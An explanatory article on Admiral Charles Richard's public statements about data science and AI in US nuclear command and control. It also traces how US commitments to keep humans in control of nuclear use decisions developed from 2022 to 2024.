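# Admiral Charles Richard on AI, automated decision support and human control of nuclear weapons

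## Who is Charles Richard, and how does the United States decide to use nuclear weapons?

Charles Richard is a retired US Navy admiral who commanded US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces, from November 2019 to December 2022. Since then he has argued in print for using artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. His remarks on AI are few and scattered, and they matter mainly because of the post he held. The STRATCOM commander advises the president on nuclear strikes and carries out any strike the president orders. Machines already do some of the work that leads up to such an order, from detecting a missile to setting out the possible responses, and they could do more of it.

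Richard trained as an electrical engineer and spent his career in submarines. In his 2019 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for VADM Charles Richard, U.S. Navy*), he said he had served at STRATCOM twice, the second time as deputy commander from September 2016 to June 2018. He then led the Navy's submarine forces before returning to STRATCOM as its head. After retiring, he taught at the University of Virginia and became a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In March 2026 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres, announced that he had become its president (IDA 2026). IDA says he directs more than 1,000 scientists, technologists and analysts.

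### The network Richard ran

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures through which a president learns of an attack and directs nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions the Pentagon assigns to it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. NC3 has to meet an "always/never" standard, which means that the president's launch order must always get through, whatever the damage, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

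NC3 grew without an overall design. It began with an Arctic radar line in the 1950s, added missile-tracking radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, and had its last major upgrade in the 1980s. In January 2021, Richard described it to reporters as a "system of systems" with 204 separate parts (U.S. Strategic Command, *Interview with the Defense Writers Group*, 2021). The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research body, cites an estimate of 250 in its *Defense Primer* (2026).

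Richard told the reporters not to expect a single replacement. A new submarine arrives one day and the Navy operates it for 42 years, he said, but "command and control doesn't work that way." STRATCOM planned numbered increments, using experiments during each one to help define the next. The first was to improve the network's position in space, harden it against cyber and cryptographic threats, retire old operating modes and begin to let commanders reconfigure the network as conditions change. He named no AI feature, but said he could not go through the full list. Under such a plan, AI could enter nuclear command with any increment, in any of some 200 systems, so there would be no single date of adoption. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernisation should include AI, and warns that moving from analogue to digital equipment increases speed but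 also creates new openings for cyber and electronic attack.

Alongside command of the forces, Richard inherited the role of NC3 Enterprise Lead. Responsibility for NC3 had long been divided among the military services and commands until Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, after a review in 2018, made STRATCOM the single operational commander for the whole network. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Richard listed the role's duties as overseeing daily operations, assessing risk across the network, setting requirements and directing systems engineering. The NC3 Enterprise Center does this work, and Richard compared it to the conductor of a big orchestra. The Air Force, the Navy and several defence agencies buy and run the systems, while an under secretary of defense manages acquisition. Richard could therefore have written a requirement for an AI tool, but another organisation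 would have had to build and pay for it. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

### Who may give the order

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department restated the rule in a 2024 report to Congress. The president does not have to consult anyone first. Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its note on launch authority.

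The formal chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to commanders such as Richard. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is outside that chain but gives advice and may pass on messages. General John Hyten, who led STRATCOM before Richard, told senators that his job would be to advise and that the president had the authority to launch. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and Richard said in 2021 that he would. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

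### From sensor to launch order

Work on the options starts years before any alarm. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate and select targets. Planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. STRATCOM planners constantly update the plans. If Russia dismantles a missile silo or digs a new one, for example, they change the target list.

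The first sign of an actual attack would be the hot exhaust plume of a large rocket engine, which infrared sensors on Space Force satellites detect almost at once. The satellites send the data to ground stations for processing, and the stations send the results to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; STRATCOM in Omaha; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain detect the missile later in its flight. Knight-Boyle estimates that these radars could find an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started.

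The next step is attack assessment, the judgement of whether an attack is under way, by whom and against what. The warning system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, a practice called "dual phenomenology". Infrared sensors on satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a fault or natural event that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way at the same time. However, neither sensor can distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. The satellite report also comes first, and a president could decide to launch before any radar data arrives. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that absolute certainty hardly exists.

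US Space Command and STRATCOM share responsibility for this stage. Space Command took over missile warning in 2019, along with the sensors and the computer system for data fusion, which combines information from several sensors into one picture. STRATCOM kept the duty to certify the warning system every year, and Richard told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would do so. The assessment itself is made by people in warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM, who tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is real.

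If that confidence is high enough, an emergency conference call begins. Usually, increasingly senior officials would join the call and bring in the president if they thought it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the senior officer on duty at the Pentagon's command center would probably bring in the president immediately. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference", which the duty officer runs. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the strike options, and the defense secretary and the chairman would add their views if the president asked. In a real emergency, some of these officials might be unreachable.

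A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", that holds secure communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. Planners simplified the book after President Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense to use quickly. The president can choose an option from the book, wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new one. Planners can design a small strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to design a strike that uses hundreds of weapons to meet new objectives, partly because lawyers would still have to review it.

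To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit", which proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command center then turns the decision into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it could take as little as a minute. Launch crews compare the message's authentication codes with codes from their own safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and the missiles launch when any two crews turn their keys. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, submarine missiles would be ready in about fifteen, and neither can be recalled after launch.

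### How little time there is

A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. If the president wanted to fire before the attack landed, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch would all have to happen within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

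Richard treated warning time as something the United States could lose. In January 2021, a reporter asked him about a study of early warning against hypersonic weapons, fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight. He replied in the U.S. Strategic Command interview that a number of things in nuclear command assume a certain amount of warning, and that the country would have to make sure the assumption held or change its posture.

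The short deadline applies only to a launch before impact. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could wait and respond later. Missiles in fixed silos create most of the pressure to hurry. A president who starts the process, for example by considering first use in a regional war, faces no such deadline. The later steps stay much the same, but officers at the command center would have time to ask what was happening and to bring advisers into the call. The argument that AI could save minutes therefore applies mainly to a launch before impact, though planners built the system for that scenario.

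### Where software already works, and where AI could enter

Computers have helped with air defence warning since the late 1950s, when a system called SAGE linked North American command centres in one of the first computer networks. The word "automation" now covers several kinds of tool:

- Fixed-rule automation follows steps that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat source passes a set brightness.
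- Machine learning derives its own rules from examples, so that a program trained on many past launches can classify a new signal without anyone having spelled out the criteria.
- Language models are machine-learning systems that train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them summarise reports or draft options, and also lets them produce fluent statements that are false.

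Engineers can check a fixed rule by reading it line by line, but they have to check a learned model largely by testing it, and there have been no real nuclear attacks on the United States to test it against.

In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support (tools that give information or options to the person who decides), and secondarily for targeting. They also see a role for it in communications. Their suggestions fit the sequence as follows.

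| Stage | What does the work now | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect heat; ground stations process the data | Earlier notice of unusual military activity |
| Fusion | A Space Command system combines sensor data | Telling warheads from decoys; fewer false alarms |
| Assessment | Radar data give likely launch and impact points; warning teams judge | Simulating threats; comparing courses of action |
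| Option planning | Planners maintain target lists and strike plans | Re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives |
| Communications | Land lines, radio and satellites carry encrypted orders | Finding routes for messages under attack or interference |

These uses would shape what the president sees and which options are ready, but none of them hands the launch decision to a machine. The stages depend on one another, so an error in fusion would carry into the assessment and then into the options.

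Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has already begun. Their evidence is indirect and consists of STRATCOM's stated priorities and work by the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. OpenAI's project lets cleared researchers try its models on advanced research tasks, and Anthropic's is an evaluation of how its model performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses. Neither project is part of the chain from satellite to launch crew.

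## What did Richard want data analysis and AI to do for nuclear commanders?

As commander of STRATCOM, Richard wanted a model of the nuclear command network, a daily estimate of the risk that deterrence would fail, and earlier warning of an attack. He did not mention AI in these requests, but he did after he retired, in an article he wrote with the head of a company that sells AI to the US military.

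In office, Richard spoke of data science, a broader term than AI. It means using statistics and computing to find patterns in large amounts of data, which includes machine learning but also a simple table of equipment failure rates. His remarks about data science therefore do not show that he wanted machine learning in nuclear command.

### Modelling the network and combining data

Three months after taking command, Richard (2020), in *Statement of Charles A. Richard, Commander, United States Strategic Command*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he wanted to "model and monitor the entire enterprise", meaning all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He supported fully funding this effort, which he admitted was complex and ambitious. He wrote that data science was "quickly proving its value to industry" and that STRATCOM needed it to assess a network whose parts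 depend on one another.

Richard proposed studying the condition of the network. A model of this kind might show which forces would lose contact with the president if a particular ground station failed. It would not determine whether an attack was under way. He specified no method and did not mention AI or machine learning in the statement. He asked for more staff, and he wanted to build prototypes quickly with industry, buy those that worked and drop the rest.

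By July 2020 Richard was reporting progress in an online interview with the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. He said he could now put the whole network on a piece of paper, with the links between its parts, the funding for each and the operational consequences. According to the transcript, U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020), he could do this both for future plans and from day to day. He did not say how much data science had contributed.

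Old equipment may not produce the readings that such a model needs. In the Brookings Institution's *The Future of Strategic Deterrence and Nuclear Modernization* (May 2021), Richard said that engineers had designed some of the network before the internet existed. He compared updating it to fitting an engine computer to a 1973 Chevelle: "There's just nothing to hook it to." He was talking about cybersecurity, but monitoring software would run into the same problem.

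Richard also used the word "fusion" for two projects that had little to do with detecting missiles. In the 2020 statement, he reported that STRATCOM was setting up a fusion capability for the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radar, radio and jamming use. It would supply data to the military commands' operations staff. When a reporter asked about the spectrum work in January 2021, Richard said it was not directly related to NC3.

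The other project was the NC3 Intelligence Fusion Center, which Richard described in the same January 2021 interview, published by U.S. Strategic Command. The center combines what US intelligence agencies know about who might attack the nuclear command network and how, and gives everyone who needs it the same standardised account. Richard named no AI tool at the center. He brought the center up when a reporter asked about the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intruders entered government networks through a software supplier. He had seen no sign that the hack had affected NC3, which he said operated in relative isolation. To decide whether missiles are on their way, officers rely on the separate system that Space Command runs.

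AI could also reach nuclear commanders through systems they share with the rest of the military, although Richard did not make that connection. The Pentagon was planning Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would connect sensors and forces across all the services. Richard told the Senate that future NC3 would draw on it for backup communications and "quick decision cycles", while keeping some elements of its own. In the July 2020 interview, he said he expected a high degree of overlap between the two, but not 100 percent, because the consequences of failure in NC3 were so great.

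### A daily estimate of whether deterrence will hold

Richard came closest to describing decision support when he spoke about an analysis called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. In the July 2020 interview, Paul Bernstein of the National Defense University asked how STRATCOM was helping regional commands prepare for limited nuclear attacks. Richard answered that within the previous six months STRATCOM had begun producing a formal daily estimate of the risk that deterrence would fail, and of the narrower risk that nuclear deterrence would fail.

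As Richard explained it, deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. The United States must be able either to keep the opponent from getting what it wants or to inflict harm that outweighs the gain. If the opponent believes that the United States can do either, restraint is the better choice. The estimate therefore has to cover what the opponent thinks as well as what weapons each side has.

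STRATCOM collects reports from the other military commands on what they see and what they are doing, including in space and cyberspace. It then puts these reports into what Richard called "my best possible emulation of the other guy's decision calculus". The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs receive the resulting assessment of how high the risk is and how much margin remains. In July 2020 Richard said the risk was low.

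He did not say whether the emulation was a computer program, a group of analysts reasoning as Russian or Chinese leaders might, or a mixture of the two. He also did not say whether the result was a percentage or a rating such as "low". The word "emulation" is therefore weak evidence of advanced software, let alone AI.

Richard acknowledged that he was applying an analytical process to something "fundamentally subjective". He defended this by saying that the consequences of failure were so large that he needed to be able to tell his superiors, at all times, what risk they were taking. He added at the Brookings Institution in May 2021 that officials could reasonably have assumed for the previous 30 years that the risk was low, but that conditions were changing.

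Writing such an estimate down is useful because analysts have to state their assumptions and can compare one day with the next. They can also ask how an action by one command, such as a bomber flight near Russia, changes the risk that another command faces. But they cannot check the estimate against experience as a weather forecaster can, by counting how often it rains on days with a predicted 10 percent chance of rain. Nuclear deterrence between major powers has never failed, so an analysis that reported low risk every day would look accurate until deterrence failed.

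Richard's later remarks on deterrence theory add to the difficulty. In *Space and Missile Defense Imperatives*, Richard (2022) told a missile defence conference in Alabama that August that classic theory left out chaotic behaviour and the "inability to predict". He had warned in 2020 that an opponent's reasoning could flip very quickly in a crisis. If so, a morning estimate could be out of date by the afternoon, just when leaders most needed it.

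He also told the conference that STRATCOM had no good theory for deterring Russia and China at the same time. He said its newer thinking about a single opponent was working "quite well" in the crisis over Ukraine, but a contest among three powers could not be split into two separate ones. He compared the problem to orbits, where three bodies need constant correction but two can settle into a stable arrangement. Separate emulations of Russia and China would leave out how each country reacts to US moves aimed at the other.

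Richard said that during the crisis over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, STRATCOM had been sending regular strategic assessments to the chairman and the defense secretary. It had also submitted the first real-world "commander's estimate" in its history, on what it would take to maintain deterrence. He did not say whether the daily risk analysis informed the assessments or the estimate.

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, later proposed a way for AI to do part of this work. In her *Foreign Affairs* article *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) suggested that intelligence agencies could build a language model from the speeches and writings of Chinese leaders and from US intelligence reports about them. Analysts could ask the model when President Xi Jinping would be willing to use force against Taiwan, or have it map out how a crisis might unfold. She thought the answers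 could be useful if the model cited the sources behind its main judgements and did not make things up. Such a model would resemble Richard's emulation of an opponent and have the same problem with testing, since a leader's speeches may not reveal what that leader would do in a nuclear crisis.

### Earlier warning of an attack

Throughout his command, Richard worried about losing warning time. In his February 2020 statement to the Senate, he wrote that the country had to "address the problem of decreased warning" and adjust its defences. He hoped future satellites could track missiles, including cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, from launch to impact. He wrote that ground radars could not do this alone because of geography and the way the newer missiles fly.

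Richard told reporters in January 2021 that nuclear command assumes it will have some warning. STRATCOM was then assessing what early warning of newer weapons would require. He said the results would go into a larger plan for missile warning and missile defence that STRATCOM was drawing up with Space Command, the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency.

By August 2022 Richard was calling missile warning the "number one thing I need". China had tested a hypersonic weapon that travelled partway around the Earth in orbit, and he doubted anyone had fully thought through what it meant. Such weapons could shorten warning time and make an attacker harder to identify. He also thought officials underestimated an older threat, ordinary cruise missiles on quiet submarines.

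Richard told the conference, as he had told the reporters, that the country could either secure early warning or change its posture. He added that it had once had no warning at all and had arranged its forces to compensate. To change posture now, he said, it could disperse its forces, harden their bases, keep more spares or make more of its forces mobile. To secure warning, he wanted new sensors and an end to separate data networks for each service. He did not mention AI in these remarks.

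Richard said he needed warning to know how to "posture and dispose my forces", whereas the usual argument for it concerns a president with ten minutes to decide. He said at the Brookings Institution that he was not allowed to write a plan that required a time-urgent decision by the president. Bombers show most clearly why he needed warning. He explained at the same event that they are not on alert from day to day, and that returning them to alert takes time and a presidential order. A few days' notice of a developing crisis could therefore help far more in readying them than a few extra minutes after a missile launch.

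### The article with Anshu Roy

Richard's successor at STRATCOM, General Anthony Cotton, did speak openly about AI, telling a military intelligence conference in 2024 that it "will enhance our decision-making capabilities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* covers that speech and mentions Richard only as a predecessor who had also addressed NC3 modernisation. Writers looking for a STRATCOM view of AI sometimes first find Cotton's words, which are not evidence of Richard's own view.

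Richard argued for AI in an article he wrote with Anshu Roy, the founder of the AI company Rhombus Power. Rebecca Grant summarised the article in *Navy Admiral Pushes Pentagon To Use AI Tools Now*, an undated post for the Lexington Institute, a think tank in Virginia. She describes Richard as retired, so she wrote the post after he gave up command in December 2022. She quotes a few passages from the article and paraphrases the rest, but doesn't give its title, date or publisher.

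Richard and Roy argue that AI is "ready now" and that the military should build it into everyday work at every level. According to Grant, they see uses for it ranging from Pentagon budgets to developing crises. They write that national security planners already use AI "to aggregate early indicators" and so warn decision-makers about threats much earlier than before. The passages Grant quotes include no example or measurement to support this claim.

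They also suggest that new kinds of data can reveal "unmaskable signatures", signs of activity that an opponent cannot hide. An army preparing to move, for instance, has to shift fuel and vehicles even if it keeps its orders secret. The software would compare an opponent's current and past activity to help officials understand the situation and judge what might come next. Grant connects this argument to "grey zone" operations, in which China and other countries apply pressure without starting open war.

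Richard and Roy accept that AI will sometimes be wrong but, in Grant's paraphrase, think commanders can use it if the inputs are transparent, the users are humble about its output, and people follow a rigorous process for reaching a judgement. They also see culture as an obstacle, and want leaders to insist that their organisations use AI tools now. Grant reports no test of how far transparency and rigour can protect a commander from a machine's errors.

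Grant mentions nuclear weapons only when she describes Richard's career. Nothing in her account of the article concerns a nuclear decision, a launch order or NC3. Citing the article as a call for AI in nuclear command would be a mistake, even though Richard, who co-wrote it, used to command U.S. nuclear forces.

Still, the kind of warning it describes would matter to a nuclear commander. Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, signs that an opponent is preparing to act, from tactical warning, the detection of an attack that has begun. Satellites and radars that spot a missile in flight give tactical warning, which can last no longer than the missile's flight. Early indicators could give strategic warning days or weeks ahead. In 2022 Richard had asked for "new capabilities left of launch", meaning before a missile is fired, but he did not name AI as the way to get them.

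A false strategic warning would do a different kind of harm. Officials would have time to look for other evidence before acting on it, but if they put bombers on alert in response, the opponent might see this as preparation for a US attack.

### Rhombus Power's work for STRATCOM

Roy, one of the article's two authors, has a commercial interest in its argument that the Pentagon should buy AI. Just Security's *Anshu Roy*, an author page on a national security website, identifies him as founder and chief executive of Rhombus Power and architect of Guardian, an AI platform that several government agencies use. The New Republic reported that the company won a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Grant does not mention the company in her summary, so her readers would not learn of Roy's interest.

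In her *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2023, Flournoy wrote that STRATCOM, Richard's old command, was using Rhombus's AI to help alert its staff when nuclear-armed missiles moved, including missiles that had often gone unnoticed before. This is the most direct public link between an AI product and the warning that STRATCOM receives, but it rests on a single sentence, in which Flournoy disclosed that she was an adviser to Rhombus.

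She did not name the country whose missiles the system followed, say how often it missed a movement or raised a false alarm, or explain its method. Elsewhere in the essay she described how analysts train a model to search thousands of images for one kind of object, such as a mobile missile, and to send an alert when a new one appears in a chosen area. Rhombus may do something similar, or it may combine images with other data.

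Finding a missile on a truck is a different task from detecting one in flight. A country can hide and move truck-mounted missiles, and a STRATCOM commander who knows that they have left their bases learns something about both the danger and the targets. The same information could help the commander estimate the opponent's intentions. Satellites and radars would still be needed to confirm that an attack had begun.

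The New Republic also cited a 2024 report in the trade publication *Carrier Management* that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The client could be STRATCOM, but the account doesn't establish that. China has imposed sanctions on the company over its work for Taiwan's military. The sanctions suggest that Beijing takes that work seriously, but they are little evidence of how well the software performs.

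Flournoy's essay appeared ten months after Richard left STRATCOM, and she did not say when the command began using the system. He may have approved it, inherited it or never seen it in use. It is also unclear whether Rhombus has ever paid him. Grant mentions no paid role for him in her short summary, but she also leaves out Roy's position at the company, so the omission does not show that Richard had none.

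## What has Richard said about who decides, and how does it compare with US policy?

Richard does not appear to have said in public whether a machine could ever decide to use nuclear weapons, or which steps towards a launch humans must control. While he commanded STRATCOM, he spoke several times about who may order a nuclear strike, but only about the roles of the president, Congress and the military. US commitments on the roles of people and machines come from government documents, most of them issued late in his command or after it. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warning before it and the launch after it.

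### Lawful orders and civilian control

At Richard's confirmation hearing on 24 October 2019, Senator Jeanne Shaheen reminded him that General John Hyten, then the STRATCOM commander, had said in 2017 that he would push back against an illegal order from the president. She asked what Richard would do. He answered that he would execute all lawful orders and "will not execute any that are not" (transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Charles A. Richard*, 2019).

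Shaheen pressed Richard on how to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. He said that the definition was strict, that officers train in it and that military lawyers advise them. He did not give the definition at the hearing but offered to supply it later. He said he would not go further because a commander who promised anything other than to follow lawful orders would start to call civilian control of the military into question.

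In the January 2021 interview that U.S. Strategic Command published, Richard again said he would follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones. He said that who should hold the authority to launch is a political question, and he advised no change.

Richard gave his fullest answer at the Brookings Institution on 7 May 2021. Michael O'Hanlon, the moderator, asked whether there were enough checks on a president who could order a strike without Congress. Richard replied that this was a question of how the country wanted civilians to control its military, and that he could design a command system to suit whatever it chose. He referred the audience to recent testimony by General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and stressed Kehler's point that the military must have no doubt about who has the authority to give the order. He accepted that the system could be improved, but warned that changes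 could have significant side effects.

Civilian control and human control are different. Civilian control means that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide when to use force, and officers carry out those decisions. Human control, in the debate about AI, means that people make or supervise a decision instead of leaving it to a machine. A general who launched missiles without the president's permission would break civilian control, although a human had made the decision. If a president switched on a system that fired automatically when it detected an attack, that would respect civilian control, but no person would decide at the moment of launch.

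The two are connected in one way, because officers can refuse an unlawful order only if they can read and judge it before it reaches the missiles. If software relayed orders straight to the missiles, the refusal that Richard promised would no longer be possible. Richard did not make this argument himself.

### Phrases that are easy to misread

Richard used the phrase "man-in-the-loop" at the 2019 hearing, but he was talking about bombers, not software that assesses an attack or advises a president. Explaining why the United States keeps bombers as well as missiles, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that bombers offer "a signaling and man-in-the-loop opportunity" that the other systems lack. A bomber has a crew, and commanders can call it back after take-off, which they cannot do with a missile.

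He mentioned AI once at that hearing, when he listed it with hypersonic weapons and quantum technology as technologies the country would have to "be ready to defend" against. No senator asked him about AI in nuclear command. In earlier written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he had agreed to give his personal views when asked, even if they differed from the administration's.

At the Brookings event, Richard said that all US nuclear weapons are under "positive control", by which he meant that they do exactly what the president orders and nothing else. When O'Hanlon asked about the term "hair-trigger alert", which critics use for missiles ready to launch within minutes, Richard rejected it. He said a car has only two safeguards against starting by itself, a key fob and a button, whereas nuclear weapons have scores of "technical, procedural, and personnel interlocks".

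The personnel interlocks are probably steps that require a person, such as launch crews turning their keys. His mention of them is the closest Richard came to describing human control over the weapons. But he was describing existing safeguards, and he did not say that the military must keep them if it adopts AI.

### What Richard said about AI in March 2022

In office Richard usually spoke of data science, but he discussed AI by name in his written statement to the Senate on 8 March 2022. He said STRATCOM had set up a Command Data and AI Center to work on its "most intractable problems" with advanced AI and machine learning. He did not say what the problems were, or whether any of them involved missile warning or strike options. He also reported that the command was hiring specialists to build and run the computing infrastructure, and had completed a 90-day pilot on using commercial industry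 and unclassified data from unusual sources.

He gave this account in a part of the statement about cybersecurity and new technology for the nuclear command network, so he clearly saw AI as relevant to that network. But the statement doesn't show that the network was using AI. A data center at STRATCOM headquarters could just as well serve maintenance, intelligence or the command's other missions.

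Richard wrote that STRATCOM would use AI in ways consistent with the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020. The principles require staff to exercise appropriate judgement, remain responsible for AI systems and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to all military AI and do not mention nuclear weapons. By citing them, Richard accepted a general duty of human responsibility, but he did not say which nuclear decisions a person must make.

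He also wrote that the center followed recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created. In its 2021 final report, the commission also urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review. Richard did not mention that recommendation when he described the center.

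At the hearing that day, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Richard what role AI would play in future non-nuclear systems for command and decision-making. In the transcript from U.S. Strategic Command (2022), he talked about how nuclear and conventional command networks overlap and did not mention AI. He told another senator that the country could not afford to build two completely separate systems.

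Later in the hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said that leaders would have only minutes to respond to a nuclear threat. Richard disagreed, saying that he was not allowed to put a president in that position and that the nation "always has the time to make a fully informed decision". He had made the same point at Brookings, where he added that being *able* to decide quickly helps deter an opponent.

These remarks weaken the argument that AI would save a president valuable minutes, although Richard did not discuss with Kelly the missiles the country might lose in their silos if it waited.

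### How the US commitment developed

In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration listed better "decision support technology" among its plans for nuclear command but made no promise to keep people in control of it. Richard told senators in 2019 that he supported the review's recommendations. The question had singled out a new low-yield warhead, so his answer is weak evidence of his views on decision support.

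The United States made the promise explicit in July 2022, when it submitted a joint paper with Britain and France to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration made a similar promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

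Richard was still in command of STRATCOM, which had helped prepare the review. He told the Senate in March 2022 that the command was fully involved up to the level of the defense secretary and had led parts of the work. In July a reporter asked him about declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. In U.S. Strategic Command's *2022 Deterrence Symposium Adm. Richard Media Availability* (2022), he said he supported the review's conclusions and recommended no further changes.

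That is the closest link between Richard and the human-in-the-loop commitment. It shows that he backed the review as a whole three months before it was made public, but not that he wrote the sentence on human control, asked for it or had it in mind when he answered.

In February 2023 the State Department proposed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which included the commitment from the 2022 joint paper. The version that other countries joined in November 2023 had no nuclear clause. The promise that the United States had made with Britain and France still stood, but the new signatories made no such promise.

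In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited agencies from removing the human from the steps the posture review covered. The following month Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress included a statement on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal 2025.

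| Text | What it covers | What kind of text it is |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint political commitment |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or stop nuclear use | Administration policy |
| Declaration on military AI, February 2023 | The same steps as the joint paper | Non-binding US proposal |
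| Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | No nuclear clause | Non-binding declaration by many states |
| National security AI framework, October 2024 | The same steps as the posture review | Directive to US agencies |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two leaders |
| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, checking that orders are genuine, and the working of weapons | Statement of policy in law |

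### What the wording leaves open

The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment much broader than a ban on machines that launch missiles, because it also covers the warning and the options that a president receives. But the commitment applies only to "critical" actions, and the posture review does not define that term. Satellites and ground stations already detect and process the heat of a rocket launch automatically, so the policy can hardly require a person to perform every task. More plausibly, it requires a person to review the results before they reach the president, though the posture review does not specify how much checking that person must do.

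Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower limit. Under their statement, software could assess the attack and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. Writers often describe this limit loosely. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says the two leaders agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Execution includes sending the order and firing the missile, neither of which the official wording mentions.

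In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The act covers launch more clearly than the Biden-Xi statement does, but it does not specify who must review the warning. It also sets no penalty for breaking the policy.

Some experts favour broad wording. Lin (2025) proposes five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, including meaningful human control in nuclear "decision-making processes". A process includes the steps before a decision, so this principle is closer to the 2022 commitment than to the Biden-Xi statement. The word "meaningful" also suggests that it would not be enough for a person merely to approve whatever the machine produces.

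Military officials sometimes use looser language. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials say that humans will always need to be in the loop, or at least "on the loop". A person *in* the loop has to act before the process can continue, while a person *on* the loop watches and can step in, but the process continues if they do nothing. The officials also say that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, so "on the loop" may refer only to supporting tasks. For actions critical to a nuclear decision, though, having a person on the loop would not meet the 2022 wording.

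The texts also differ in how long they last. A posture review sets out the policy of the administration that issues it. A president can withdraw a directive to agencies, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the AI policies he inherited from Biden. The provision in the defence act remains law unless Congress changes it, which it could do in a later defence act. Whether the Biden-era wording is still US policy as of December 2026 therefore depends on later defence acts, the status of the 2024 framework and any newer posture review.

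### How his successors differ

In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton addressed the question that Richard had not, telling reporters that STRATCOM had no plans for an automated launch system like the one in the 1983 film *WarGames* (The Washington Times, 2024). He saw AI as a tool to help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data.

In the October 2024 speech that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, Cotton said AI could give leaders more "decision space", but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He called for "a human decision in the loop". Some people took the speech to mean he wanted AI to decide on nuclear war. A month later, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said this was "absolutely not what I said", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*.

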